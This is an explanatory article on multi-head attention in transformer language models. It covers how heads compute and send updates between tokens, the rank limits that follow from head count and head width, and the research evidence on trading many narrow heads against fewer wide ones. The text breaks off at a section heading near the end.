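# Multi-head attention: how separate heads carry different updates between tokens, and what limits their number

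## How attention moves information between tokens

Multi-head attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one position in a text to another. The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. Each attention layer contains several "heads", small separate computations that run in parallel on the same text. The model's designer chooses how many heads a layer has and how wide each one is. The benefits and drawbacks of that choice depend on what a single head can do.

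*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". To generate text, a program draws one word from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model actually works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but a twelve-word German title by Einstein splits into 27 tokens.

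### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of D numbers, where D is the model width. The original transformer of 2017 had D = 512. OpenAI's GPT-3 has D = 12,288, and the largest Llama 3.1 model, from Meta, has D = 16,384. The starting vector comes from a lookup table, so "it" begins with the same entry in every sentence. (Many models also add a vector that marks the token's position.)

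In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with a version that ends in "too wide". "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A model that reads from left to right processes "it" before reaching "tired" or "wide", so a useful vector for "it" at that point might hold something of both the chicken and the road. This content has to come from other tokens, because "it" alone is too little to predict from.

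Each layer adds to a token's vector, so the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small transformers, calls this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate, each adding an update to every token's vector. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately, using the same weights at every position: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero (in the original design) and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to D numbers. In the 2017 model the intermediate list had 2,048 entries. Only the attention layer moves information between tokens. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual depth at 12 to 96 or more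 such pairs of layers. Current models also rescale each vector before it enters a layer, a step called layer normalisation, which the 2017 design placed after the layer. After the last layer, another matrix turns each token's final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the model converts these scores into next-token probabilities.

### One head, step by step

In *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) use the phrase "A fluffy blue creature" to explain an imagined head that passes the meaning of adjectives to the noun that follows them. They warn that real heads are much harder to interpret, but the arithmetic is the same.

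Write x_i for the residual stream vector of token i, as a row of D numbers. The head has three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each with D rows and d columns, where d is the head dimension. They turn every token's vector into three shorter ones:

q_i = x_i W_Q (the query), k_i = x_i W_K (the key), v_i = x_i W_V (the value)

The query represents what is relevant to token i, the key represents the features of a token that a query can match, and the value represents the information that token passes to token i if the match is good. In the imagined head, W_Q maps "creature" to a query that aligns with the keys of "fluffy" and "blue".

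Next the head compares the query of the reading token i with the key of each token j. It takes their dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and divides by the square root of d:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues explained why in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, a typical score would be around 8 in size, and wider heads would produce larger scores. They suspected that scores that large push the next step to an extreme where the training signal almost vanishes. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

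Then comes the causal mask. During training a model predicts the next token at every position of a passage at once, so a token that could read ahead would simply find the answer. To prevent this, the head sets s_ij to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

A masked score becomes a weight of exactly zero, and the weights of each reading token sum to one. Suppose d = 4, and the query of "creature" has dot products of 0, 4, 4 and 0 with the keys of "A", "fluffy", "blue" and "creature". Dividing by √d = 2 gives 0, 2, 2 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.06, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.06. Without the division, the two adjectives would have weights of about 0.49 each, and the other two tokens less than 0.01 each.

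The head then averages the value vectors with these weights:

z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

So "creature" receives 0.44 of the value of "fluffy", 0.44 of the value of "blue" and small fractions of the other two values. The sum of these has d entries, and a fourth matrix, W_O, with d rows and D columns, maps it back to D entries. The layer then adds this vector, the head's value update, to the residual stream of "creature".

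In practice a computer does this for all tokens together. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the attention formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

with the mask applied before the softmax where the model needs one. The matrix QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a million of them per head.

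### Several heads in one layer

A multi-head layer runs H of these computations in parallel, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. It then joins the H short outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix:

MultiHead(X) = Concat(head_1, …, head_H) W_O, where head_h = Attention(X W_Q^h, X W_K^h, X W_V^h)

X is the matrix of all token vectors, and the superscript h labels the head, not a power. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, D = 512, H = 8 and d = 64, so joining the eight outputs for a token gives a vector of 512 numbers again.

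The original transformer translated English into German and French using an encoder and a decoder. The six-layer encoder processed the source sentence, and its heads could attend to tokens in both directions. The six-layer decoder generated the translation, with masked heads that attended to the tokens already written and other heads that attended to the encoder's output. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder, without the connection to an encoder, but their heads work in the same way.

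"Attention Is All You Need" uses eight heads rather than one because several heads let the model attend to different kinds of information at different positions, while with a single head "averaging inhibits this". For example, if a single head at "it" in the chicken sentence gives half its weight to "chicken" and half to "road", the head outputs the midpoint of two value vectors, and quite different pairs of vectors can have the same midpoint. Two heads can read the two words separately and write them into different parts of the residual stream. This argument concerns one token that reads from several others, and the paper supports it with a short experiment on head counts rather than a proof.

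Joining the outputs and multiplying by one matrix makes the heads look more entangled than they are. The large matrix W_O has H × d rows. Cut it into H blocks of d rows each, W_O^1 to W_O^H. By the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication, the first head's output meets only the first block, the second head's output only the second block, and so on:

Concat(z^1, …, z^H) W_O = z^1 W_O^1 + z^2 W_O^2 + … + z^H W_O^H

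If two heads with d = 1 output 3 and 5, and the two rows of W_O are (1, 0) and (2, 1), then the joined vector (3, 5) times W_O is (13, 5). The first head contributes 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) and the second contributes 5 × (2, 1) = (10, 5), which add up to the same vector.

Elhage and colleagues use this identity to treat heads as independent parts that each add their own vector to the residual stream. Implementations keep the joined form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. McCormick (2025) points out in *Patterns and Messages* that the running code therefore never produces the separate full-length vectors, though anyone who wants to inspect a head can compute them. He also notes that the sum is unweighted. The output matrix mixes the heads only in the sense that it adds them up, though introductions often describe it as a mixing step. Heads in the same layer do not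 use each other's results.

### Where to read and what to copy

The same kind of rearrangement works inside a single head. Put the value and output steps together and the update that token i receives is

Σ_j a_ij (x_j W_V W_O)

The attention weight a_ij depends on both the reading token and the token it reads from, through the query of one and the key of the other. The vector in brackets depends on token j alone. So a head does two jobs that come apart cleanly. W_Q and W_K settle where each token reads. The product W_V W_O, which is the head's OV map, settles what the head copies from a token and in what form it arrives. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so in their notation the order is W_O W_V.)

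A head therefore computes one vector per source token and sends it to every token that attends to that source, scaled by the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues describe a side effect of this in models with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Suppose a head that attends to "keep" raises the probability of "mind" after "in", as in "keep in mind", and of "bay" after "at", as in "keep at bay". The head copies the same information from "keep" to both "in" and "at", so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their small models, and they expected other parts of a larger model to hide them partly but not entirely.

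The separation holds only within one layer. Heads in earlier layers change the vectors x_i and x_j before a later layer reads them, so they influence both where that layer's heads read and what those heads copy.

The OV map also has a limited rank, which is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first, so every output lies on a single line. An OV map is a D × D matrix, but everything it copies must pass through a value vector of d numbers, so its rank is at most d. In the 2017 model, D is 512 and d is 64, so the rank is at most 64.

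In GPT-3, which has 96 heads of dimension 128 in each layer, the map each head uses to compute its updates has rank at most 128 out of a possible 12,288, or about one percent. Sanderson and Sun calculate that a full-rank map would need about 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) per head, while the two thin matrices used instead together need about 3.1 million.

### Loss, perplexity, the KV cache and the fixed budget

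Experiments on head count mostly score a model by how well it predicts text. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Validation loss is the average over text that the model did not train on, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Lower is better for both. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it guessed at random among four options. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had a perplexity of 4.92 on its English-to-German development set, or a loss of about 1.59. They caution that this perplexity is per word piece and should not be compared with perplexities per whole word.

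When a model generates text, it writes one token at a time. For each new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and then averages their values. Those keys and values do not change, so the program stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. At the sizes of the 2017 base model, each token adds 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers to the cache per self-attention layer, or about a million per layer for a text of 1,000 tokens. Old queries are not stored because each step uses only the newest token's query. Some later designs shrink the cache by sharing one set of keys and values among several query heads.

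Comparisons between head counts usually keep the number of heads, H, times the head dimension, d, constant. With a total of 512, a layer can have one head of dimension 512, eight of 64 or 32 of 16. The query, key, value and output matrices together hold about 1.05 million parameters in every case, and "Attention Is All You Need" describes the computation for its eight heads as similar to that for one full-width head. But adding heads under this rule makes all of them narrower, so if 32 heads do worse than eight, the cause may be the small dimension rather than the number of heads. Holding d at 64 while adding heads separates these two effects, but the layer then has more parameters and needs more computation and a larger KV cache.

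## The case for many heads: each can send a different update

Under a fixed budget, adding heads makes each head narrower. The main reason to add them anyway is that several heads can send different content from one token to the different tokens that attend to it. By the formula for the value update, a single head can send them only the same vector, scaled by different amounts. Vaswani and colleagues argued for multiple heads from the reverse case, in which one token attends to several others.

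### One source token, many readers

In a layer with one head, the part of token i's update that comes from token j is

m_ij = a_ij u_j, where u_j = x_j W_V W_O

Within one head, all tokens that attend to token j receive the same vector u_j, scaled by attention weights that are never negative, so they can receive more or less of it but not its opposite. In *Transformer Reconstructed with Dynamic Value Attention*, Wang (2025) counts this among the main limitations of the transformer and treats multiple heads as a partial remedy.

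With H heads the messages add up:

m_ij = a_ij^1 u_j^1 + … + a_ij^H u_j^H, where u_j^h = x_j W_V^h W_O^h

To see how many different messages this allows, let r tokens read from token j and stack their messages as the rows of a matrix M_j. The matrix factors into two smaller ones:

M_j = A_j U_j

A_j has r rows and H columns and holds the weight that each reader gives to token j in each head. U_j has H rows and D columns and holds the vectors u_j^1 to u_j^H. A product of two matrices never has a higher rank than either factor, so M_j has rank at most H. Even if a thousand tokens read from token j, the messages they receive are all combinations of the same H vectors.

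This bound does not depend on the head dimension d. A wider head has an OV map of higher rank, so what it copies can vary in more ways from one source token to the next, but it still produces only one vector for each source token. If a total dimension of 512 is divided among the heads, each token can send updates in at most one direction with one head of dimension 512, eight directions with eight heads of 64, and 32 directions with 32 heads of 16. In each layer of GPT-3, a token can send updates in at most 96 directions in a 12,288-dimensional space.

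The "keep in mind" error that Elhage and colleagues found illustrates the case of a single head (H = 1). With two heads, "in" can read "keep" mostly through a head that raises "mind", while "at" can read "keep" mostly through a head that raises "bay".

The bound applies to one source token in one layer. A reader's total update is a sum over all the tokens it attends to, so two readers that attend to different tokens can get quite different updates even from a single head. Over L layers, a token can also send up to L × H vectors. The derivation assumes that nothing after the weighted sum depends on the reader, so the bound doesn't apply to some newer designs that add a reader-dependent gate there.

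### "Maria" in numbers

In the sentence "Maria from the office has lost her keys", a model that reads from left to right predicts "has" at the token "office". Choosing "has" over "have" requires the information that the subject is singular. The model predicts "her" at the token "lost", which requires the information that Maria is female. Suppose the vector for "Maria" holds both features. We can then write a message as a pair of numbers, the first for "singular" and the second for "female".

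One head that copies both features has u = (1, 1). If its attention weight on "Maria" is 0.9 at "office" and 0.1 at "lost", the messages are (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). The two features arrive in the same proportion at both places, whatever the weights. The head could copy only the number, with u = (1, 0), but then "lost" would receive no information about gender.

With two heads, let the first copy only the number and the second only the gender, so that u^1 = (1, 0) and u^2 = (0, 1). The weights on "Maria" and the resulting messages are then:

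| Reader | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Message from "Maria" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "office" (predicts the verb) | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| "lost" (predicts the pronoun) | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) |

Neither message is a multiple of the other, so together they have rank 2. Each reader gets nine times as much of the feature it needs as of the other feature.

A reader's weights must sum to one within each head, so when "lost" gives "Maria" only 0.1 in the first head, the other 0.9 must go to other tokens. It can go to a token whose value vector in that head is zero, such as a marker at the start of the text, and then it adds nothing to the update. If only these two tokens are considered, "Maria" gets a weight of 0.9 when its score is ln 9, or about 2.2, above the marker's, and a weight of 0.1 when its score is the same amount below. The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the update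 always includes a little of the unwanted feature.

A third reader with weights of 0.5 in both heads would get (0.5, 0.5), the average of the other two readers' messages. If "Maria" also carried a third feature, such as being a name, two heads could not send each of the three features separately to its own reader.

Wang illustrates the same idea with "hot girl drinks hot water". One head gives "hot" the value "lovely" and a second gives it the value "heated"; "girl" receives only the first value and "water" only the second. But "hot" appears twice in that sentence, so a single head could give the two occurrences different values once position or context makes their vectors differ. "Maria" is one token with one vector, so a single head can give it only one value.

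Real models move such features with attention heads. In models slightly larger than the ones in their main study, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows the number feature through Pythia-1b, an open model with eight heads of dimension 256 in each layer. In "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to predict "are" rather than "is" at the token "cabinet", and one head in a late layer is mostly responsible for moving the number feature there.

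Normally the odds were about 32 to 1 in favour of the right verb. When Yao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its average, the odds fell to about 3 to 1. When they replaced it with the head's output on a matching sentence that had the noun switched between singular and plural ("key" and "keys"), the odds became about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the wrong verb. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional value output accounted for nearly all of this effect, and changing the other 255 dimensions made almost no difference.

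Their sentence pairs differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, so the result doesn't show what else the head copies. But it clearly shows that a useful message can take up just one direction in a head with room for 256. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found much the same in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, where one head writes the subject's number in a single direction, with positive values for plural and negative values for singular.

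There is less evidence that the verb and the pronoun get their information separately. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, the parts of the network that compute the grammatical number of a subject and of a referent barely overlap, although both are in the same block. This is consistent with separate updates but does not show that separate heads send them. The same work found no single circuit whose removal did much damage to subject-verb agreement, perhaps because several circuits compute the number redundantly.

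### Could the reader filter later?

However, one head could send (1, 1) to both readers. The layers that follow can treat each token differently, so they could use the feature needed at each reader and ignore the other. The bound limits only what attention delivers in one step.

The feed-forward layer can do this with very little machinery. Let s be 1 if the subject is singular and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 at tokens where a verb comes next and 0 elsewhere. A neuron that computes

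max(0, s + f − 1)

outputs s where a verb comes next and zero everywhere else. So it passes the number on at "office" and blocks it at "lost", and a second neuron can do the reverse for gender. Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified a neuron, in the feed-forward layer right after their attention head, that reads the number direction and promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular ones when it is negative.

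Often the model does not need to filter at all. If the female feature reaches "office", it may raise the probability of "her" relative to "his", but neither word is likely to follow "Maria from the office", so the prediction is barely worse.

The reply is therefore correct but incomplete. A model with one head can still handle "Maria", but it has to do the work elsewhere, which takes more space and more depth.

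#### The cost in space

Everything a head delivers takes up directions in the reader's residual stream, even if the reader doesn't use it. Elhage and colleagues expect this space to be in high demand. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. They saw hints that some neurons and heads mainly delete what other layers wrote. The filter above also leaves the original (1, 1) in place and writes its output alongside it. It needs one neuron for each feature that each kind of reader should keep.

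Filtering also works only if a neuron can still separate the content it receives. If "office" divides its attention between "Maria" and another noun, and one head writes the grammatical number of both nouns along the same direction, "office" receives only the weighted sum. A neuron reading that sum can't tell what each noun contributed, although it can ignore the direction altogether.

*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) proves one of the known lower bounds on head count by working out how many parameters it can take to separate such mixtures. In its simplest example, a one-layer transformer has to compute the sum of the largest and smallest numbers in a list. With two heads, one can track the maximum and the other the minimum, and the feed-forward layer only has to add them. A single head has to fit information about both into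 one fixed-length vector, which the feed-forward layer then has to separate. Yu and colleagues proved that with one head, the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the length of the list.

One head is enough if its width grows in proportion to the list's length. It can then copy the whole list into one vector and leave the rest to the feed-forward layer, though Yu and colleagues call this impractical. Their task has many sources and one reader, so it differs from the "Maria" problem. Their result still indicates how much width a head needs to deliver a mixture for a later layer to sort out.

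#### The cost in depth

With one head, the feed-forward layer right after the attention layer has to filter out the unwanted features, so any computation that builds on the result may have to wait until the next feed-forward layer. Separate heads provide the wanted feature with little else mixed in, so the same layer can start computing with it right away.

The next attention layer can also filter, but the same bound applies. Suppose a head there has an OV map that copies only the number. At "office", it attends to "office" itself and copies the number into a new direction. At "lost", it attends to a token with zero value. Copying gender requires a different OV map, so the model needs either a second head or another layer, and adding a layer only postpones the need for a second head.

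A designer can generally replace heads with layers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that many papers mention in passing that h single-head layers, run in sequence, can simulate one self-attention layer with h heads. It proves the same for the layers in which a decoder attends to an encoder's output. The construction computes the heads one at a time and stores each head's result in a separate part of each token's vector. The substitution therefore requires space in the vector as well as more layers, and eight heads that could run in parallel become eight sequential steps.

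*Multi-head or Single-head* (2021) proposes a design based on this trade. It rearranges a multi-head transformer into a much deeper one with a single head per layer, keeping the total number of heads the same and the parameters and inference computation roughly the same. It argues that the deeper version can be more effective, which weakens any claim that many heads per layer are indispensable. But the deeper version can take longer to run, because more of its computation has to happen in sequence.

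*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) shows that a second head and a second layer can substitute for each other in small models trained to sort. The models were trained on sequences of length 16 and tested on longer ones. With one head per layer, some models learned a solution that needs only one attention layer and failed on the longer sequences, while others learned a solution that uses two and succeeded. With two heads per layer, every model in the comparison needed only one attention layer and handled the longer sequences.

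All 20 models with one layer and two heads lost most of their accuracy when either head was removed, even though each head was wide enough to do the task alone. These are tiny models with one artificial task, and the result does not establish that the second head helps because it sends a different update. Heads that could be removed without reducing accuracy were more common in models with four or eight heads per layer.

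The reply about filtering thus replaces a claim about what is possible with one about the resources required. Yu and colleagues conjecture that in deeper models, the number of layers times the number of heads per layer must reach the number of separate features the task combines. If they are right, extra layers can make up for missing heads, and models with dozens of layers have considerable room to use fewer heads.

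### Less interference when selecting tokens

The argument so far concerns what heads send. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) gives a separate argument based on how heads choose where to read. It applies even when each token has to find only one other token, and in that case the benefit can't come from reading several tokens at once.

Suppose a layer has to learn a fixed partner for each of m items and score that partner above every other item in the text. If the item vectors have at least m dimensions, they can all be at right angles, and one head of modest width is enough. With far more items than dimensions, the vectors overlap, so a query meant for one item partly matches the keys of others, and these small false matches add up.

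In Adler's construction, the score of the right partner grows in proportion to d. For a head that is responsible for B items, the main noise term grows like

(B / D) × √(d log m)

For the signal to stay above the noise, the head width d must be at least some constant times (B / D)² log m. A single head has to handle all m items, so B = m and it needs a width of about (m / D)² log m. If m / D heads handle D items each, each head needs a width of only about log m, and the total over all heads is about (m / D) log m. Splitting therefore reduces the total width by a factor of m / D, which is eight for 256 items in 32 dimensions, ignoring constants.

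The small models Adler trained closely followed the predicted pattern. The smallest total key width (H × d) that solved the task was about 1.19 × (m log m) / D, and the best number of heads rose roughly in line with m / D. At that threshold, each head had 5 to 24 dimensions, with a median of 11. Many single-head models did not reach the required accuracy at any width tested.

A more realistic test used a full transformer layer on top of the frozen token vectors of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 common tokens in 768 dimensions. The model had to memorise a random partner for each token. It then received 16 slots, each holding the sum of two token vectors, and had to find the slot with the query token's partner and output the other token in it. One slot held all the relevant information, so reading several had no advantage.

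With a total key width of 256 or more, many single-head runs collapsed to an accuracy of about zero, and the rest got stuck near 81 percent. Models with several heads approached perfect accuracy at a total width of 512, and four or eight heads usually did best. But at a total width of 64, eight heads of eight dimensions each were too narrow and did worse than fewer heads.

The theory assumes a single layer and many more items than dimensions, and its construction uses random item vectors of length one. The requirement for a single head holds only within that construction, as Adler says, and a cleverer single-head design might need less. The simplest version also uses the highest score from any head instead of the usual sum over heads.

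With an ordinary softmax in each head, the predicted saving shrinks from m / D to (m / D) / log m. Ignoring constants, this is slightly less than one at the sizes of the GPT-2 test, so there the experiment is better evidence than the theorem that several heads have an advantage. The advantage also depends on crowding. In a version of the task with 64 items that also used value vectors, one head failed in 16 dimensions but was competitive in 32, and with a small key budget it beat 16 very narrow heads.

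Adler offers this as an explanation of why models like GPT-3 have 96 heads per layer, replacing the idea that a token must attend to dozens of others at once. A layer may well need several heads both for this reason and because of the bound on messages. Token vectors with more dimensions would remove the interference, but each head could still send only one direction from each source token.

### Averaging over heads

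The third argument comes from statistics. If several people estimate the same quantity and make independent errors, their average is more accurate than a typical single estimate. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (Fokoué, 2026) applies this to heads. A Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts the value at a point by averaging observed values, with more weight on nearby observations. A head's weighted average of value vectors has exactly this form, with the match between query and key as the measure of nearness.

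Suppose all H heads estimate the same number. Give each the same error variance V, and let C be the covariance between the errors of any two heads. If the layer averages them with equal weights, the expected squared error is

(average bias)² + V / H + (1 − 1 / H) C

With V = 1 and eight heads, the last two terms add up to 0.125 if the heads' errors are uncorrelated, about 0.56 if C is 0.5, and 1 if all heads make identical errors. In the last case, seven of the eight heads contribute nothing. Adding heads helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

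Fokoué relates the covariance to the overlap between the heads' key matrices and defines a "head diversity index", which is 1 when the matrices pick out directions at right angles and 0 when they are identical. A higher index lowers his upper bound on the error. Under a fixed budget, adding heads makes each one narrower, and narrower heads have more bias, so there is a best width. He finds that this width grows very slowly with the amount of data, roughly as a power of its logarithm, so most of a larger budget would go to additional heads.

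The assumptions differ greatly from the conditions in a language model. The analysis assumes that tokens are independent draws from one distribution, but words in a text depend on each other. It also assumes that the target is a smooth function and that the key matrices are nearly at right angles, and it covers only one layer with already fixed matrices. Real layers also add their heads' outputs instead of averaging them, but this matters less because the output matrix can absorb the factor 1 / H.

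The assumption that all heads estimate the same target is harder to accept. Fokoué presents his result as an explanation of why trained heads specialise in different linguistic phenomena, but specialised heads estimate different things, so they have no common error for averaging to reduce. In the "Maria" example, one head delivers number and the other gender, and their average is the mixture (0.5, 0.5) that the second head was meant to prevent. Averaging could still help where several heads do the same job, for example if two heads both brought the subject's number to the verb. Fokoué reports no experiments, and he lists as an open question whether the diversity index of a trained transformer is related to its performance.

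## The case for fewer, wider heads: narrow heads select poorly

With several heads, a token can send different content to different readers, but a head is useful only if its readers attend to the right token. Under a fixed budget, doubling the number of heads halves the length of the queries and keys that each head uses to choose which tokens to attend to. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues argued in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) that this makes heads too narrow to select well. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna sharpened the argument in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024), which they revised and published as *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (2025).

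### What a narrow head cannot select

For a text of n tokens, a head's table of scores, QKᵀ / √d, has n rows and n columns. But Q and K have only d columns each, where d is the head's dimension, so the table has rank at most d. If d is 64 and the text has 1,000 tokens, at most 64 of the table's 1,000 rows are linearly independent.

The loss is easiest to see with d = 1, where each query and key is a single number. Suppose three tokens have the keys −1, 0 and 1, and three later tokens each need to read a different one of them. A later token with query 2 gets scores of −2, 0 and 2, which give weights of about 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. A query of −2 gives the same weights in reverse order. But no query gives the middle token the largest weight, because positive queries give the most weight to the largest key, negative queries give the most to the smallest, and a query of zero gives all three tokens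 a third each. Changing the keys hardly helps, because the middle key's weight stays below one half whatever the three values are.

A second dimension solves this problem, because the three keys can sit evenly around a circle and each reader's query can point at the key it needs. In principle this works for any number of tokens, but the keys get closer together as the number grows. With three keys, the right token needs a score of about 1.9 to get 90 percent of the weight. With 1,000 keys, it needs a score of about 146,000, far beyond the range in which a softmax trains well.

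Two dimensions are still too few when a token needs to attend to certain groups of tokens. If four keys lie on a circle, no query can score two opposite keys above the other two. More generally, by Radon's theorem, any d + 2 keys in d dimensions can be split into two groups such that no query scores every key in one group above every key in the other. A head of dimension 64 therefore cannot select some groups of tokens even in a text of only 66 tokens.

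The rank limit applies to the scores, and so to the logarithms of the attention weights (apart from one constant per reader), but not to the weights themselves. In the circle example, the table of scores has rank 2, but the table of weights can have rank 1,000 because each of the 1,000 readers can give almost all its weight to its own token. This requires large scores, so that the softmax turns small relative differences in score into large differences in weight.

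### The low-rank bottleneck theorem and its experiments

Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a theorem about a single head whose dimension equals the model width. If that dimension is at least n, then for any n linearly independent token vectors and any table of positive attention weights, some W_Q and W_K produce exactly that table. The proof takes the logarithms of the desired weights as scores and solves for the matrices. If the dimension is smaller than n, then for some token vectors there is a table of attention weights that no W_Q and W_K can produce.

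Their example for the second half has a width of 1 and two tokens with the vectors 1 and 0. The second token's query is always zero, so it must attend equally to both tokens and can never weight them 0.75 and 0.25. Those weights would require scores of (0, 0) for the first token and (ln 3, 0) for the second, which form a table of rank 1. A head with d = 1 could produce that table if the two token vectors were linearly independent, which requires a model width of at least 2. The obstacle is therefore the model width rather than the head dimension, so the example illustrates the rank limit less well than it seems to. *Nexus* (2025), which proposes a more flexible way to compute queries and keys, proves that standard attention can fail even when the logarithms of the desired weights form a table of rank 1. The example with three keys is the smallest in which the head's width causes the failure.

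The theorem also lets the matrices depend on the text, while a real head has to use the same matrices for every text. And because the theorem covers only one head, it implies nothing about what a layer of many narrow heads can do together, as Amsel and colleagues object.

The experiments are more informative. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained versions of BERT-large, Google's 24-layer encoder, and tested them on two tasks. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and the F1 score measures how much its answer overlaps with the correct one. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

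| Heads × head dimension | Model width | Parameters (millions) | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 336 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 × 64 | 1,024 | 336 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 336 | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 8 × 32 | 512 | 130 | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 8 × 64 | 512 | 142 | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 8 × 128 | 512 | 168 | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 8 × 256 | 512 | 218 | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 12 × 128 | 512 | 193 | 90.25 | 84.2 |
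| 16 × 128 | 512 | 218 | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 32 × 128 | 512 | 319 | 90.95 | 84.9 |

In the first three rows, which follow the fixed budget, adding heads lowers F1, but by less than half a point as the head dimension falls from 128 to 32. Going from 8 to 32 heads with the dimension held at 128 raises F1 by 1.35 points but nearly doubles the number of parameters. The two models with 218 million parameters allow a fairer comparison, in which 8 heads of dimension 256 score almost the same as 16 heads of dimension 128.

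Widening heads from 128 to 256 dimensions helped more on both tasks than widening them from 64 to 128. If the bottleneck depended on passage length, widening heads beyond 128 should have helped little, because most of the pre-training used passages of 128 tokens.

A smaller language-modelling experiment controls for parameter count. All models had six layers and a width of 256. The standard models, which divide that width among their heads, got larger feed-forward layers to match the parameters that extra heads added to the models with a fixed head dimension. The standard models performed worse beyond 16 heads, the point at which each head has 16 dimensions. With the head dimension fixed at 32, every increase in the number of heads improved performance. This is good evidence that very narrow heads hurt performance.

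The 2020 work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues is poor evidence for their proposed remedy, which is to set the head dimension to the length of the text. Heads of dimension 32 did well on their passages of up to 256 tokens. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the rule would require heads with 100,000 dimensions. *Nexus* notes that long chains of reasoning have made texts longer than the head dimension very common. The 2020 work does not favour a single giant head either. Making heads wider by having fewer of them did not improve the results, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that the number of heads and their dimension both need to be high enough.

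### One full-width head against many narrow ones

Amsel and colleagues prove that, for one natural task, a large number of narrow heads cannot make up for the weakness of each, at least in a single layer. The inputs are points on a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions. For each reader y, the layer must copy the nearest point x, much as a search engine returns the entry that best matches a query.

On this sphere the squared distance between x and y is 2 − 2(x · y), so the nearest point is the one with the largest dot product. One head with d = D can solve the task. Its score is c(x · y), with c large enough for the softmax to give nearly all the weight to the nearest point, and its OV map copies that point unchanged. The same head works for any number of points.

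The lower bound needs only two points, at right angles to each other. Which point is nearer depends on the sign of (x₁ − x₂) · y, and all D directions matter equally for that sign. A narrow head projects x₁ − x₂ onto only d directions, and the layer can only add up its heads' outputs. The bound holds even if the narrow heads can use any function of the reader and the projected points to compute attention weights, and even if their OV maps have full rank.

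To get the error below roughly 1 / D, the number of heads must exceed a constant times

2^(D − (d + 1) log₂(2D / d))

With D = 512 and d = 64, the exponent is 252, so no realistic number of heads is enough. The bound weakens as heads get wider, and at d = D / 2 the exponent is −2, so the bound excludes no number of heads. For a fixed error ε, far fewer heads are needed, roughly (D / d)^(1/ε), which grows as a power of D / d rather than exponentially.

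The 2025 version therefore adds a harder target, built from 2D² + 1 nearest-neighbour functions with different offsets. For this target, a model with narrow heads needs either exponentially many heads or exponentially large output weights even to reach a constant error. The full-width solution now uses 2D² + 2 heads instead of one.

#### What a second layer changes

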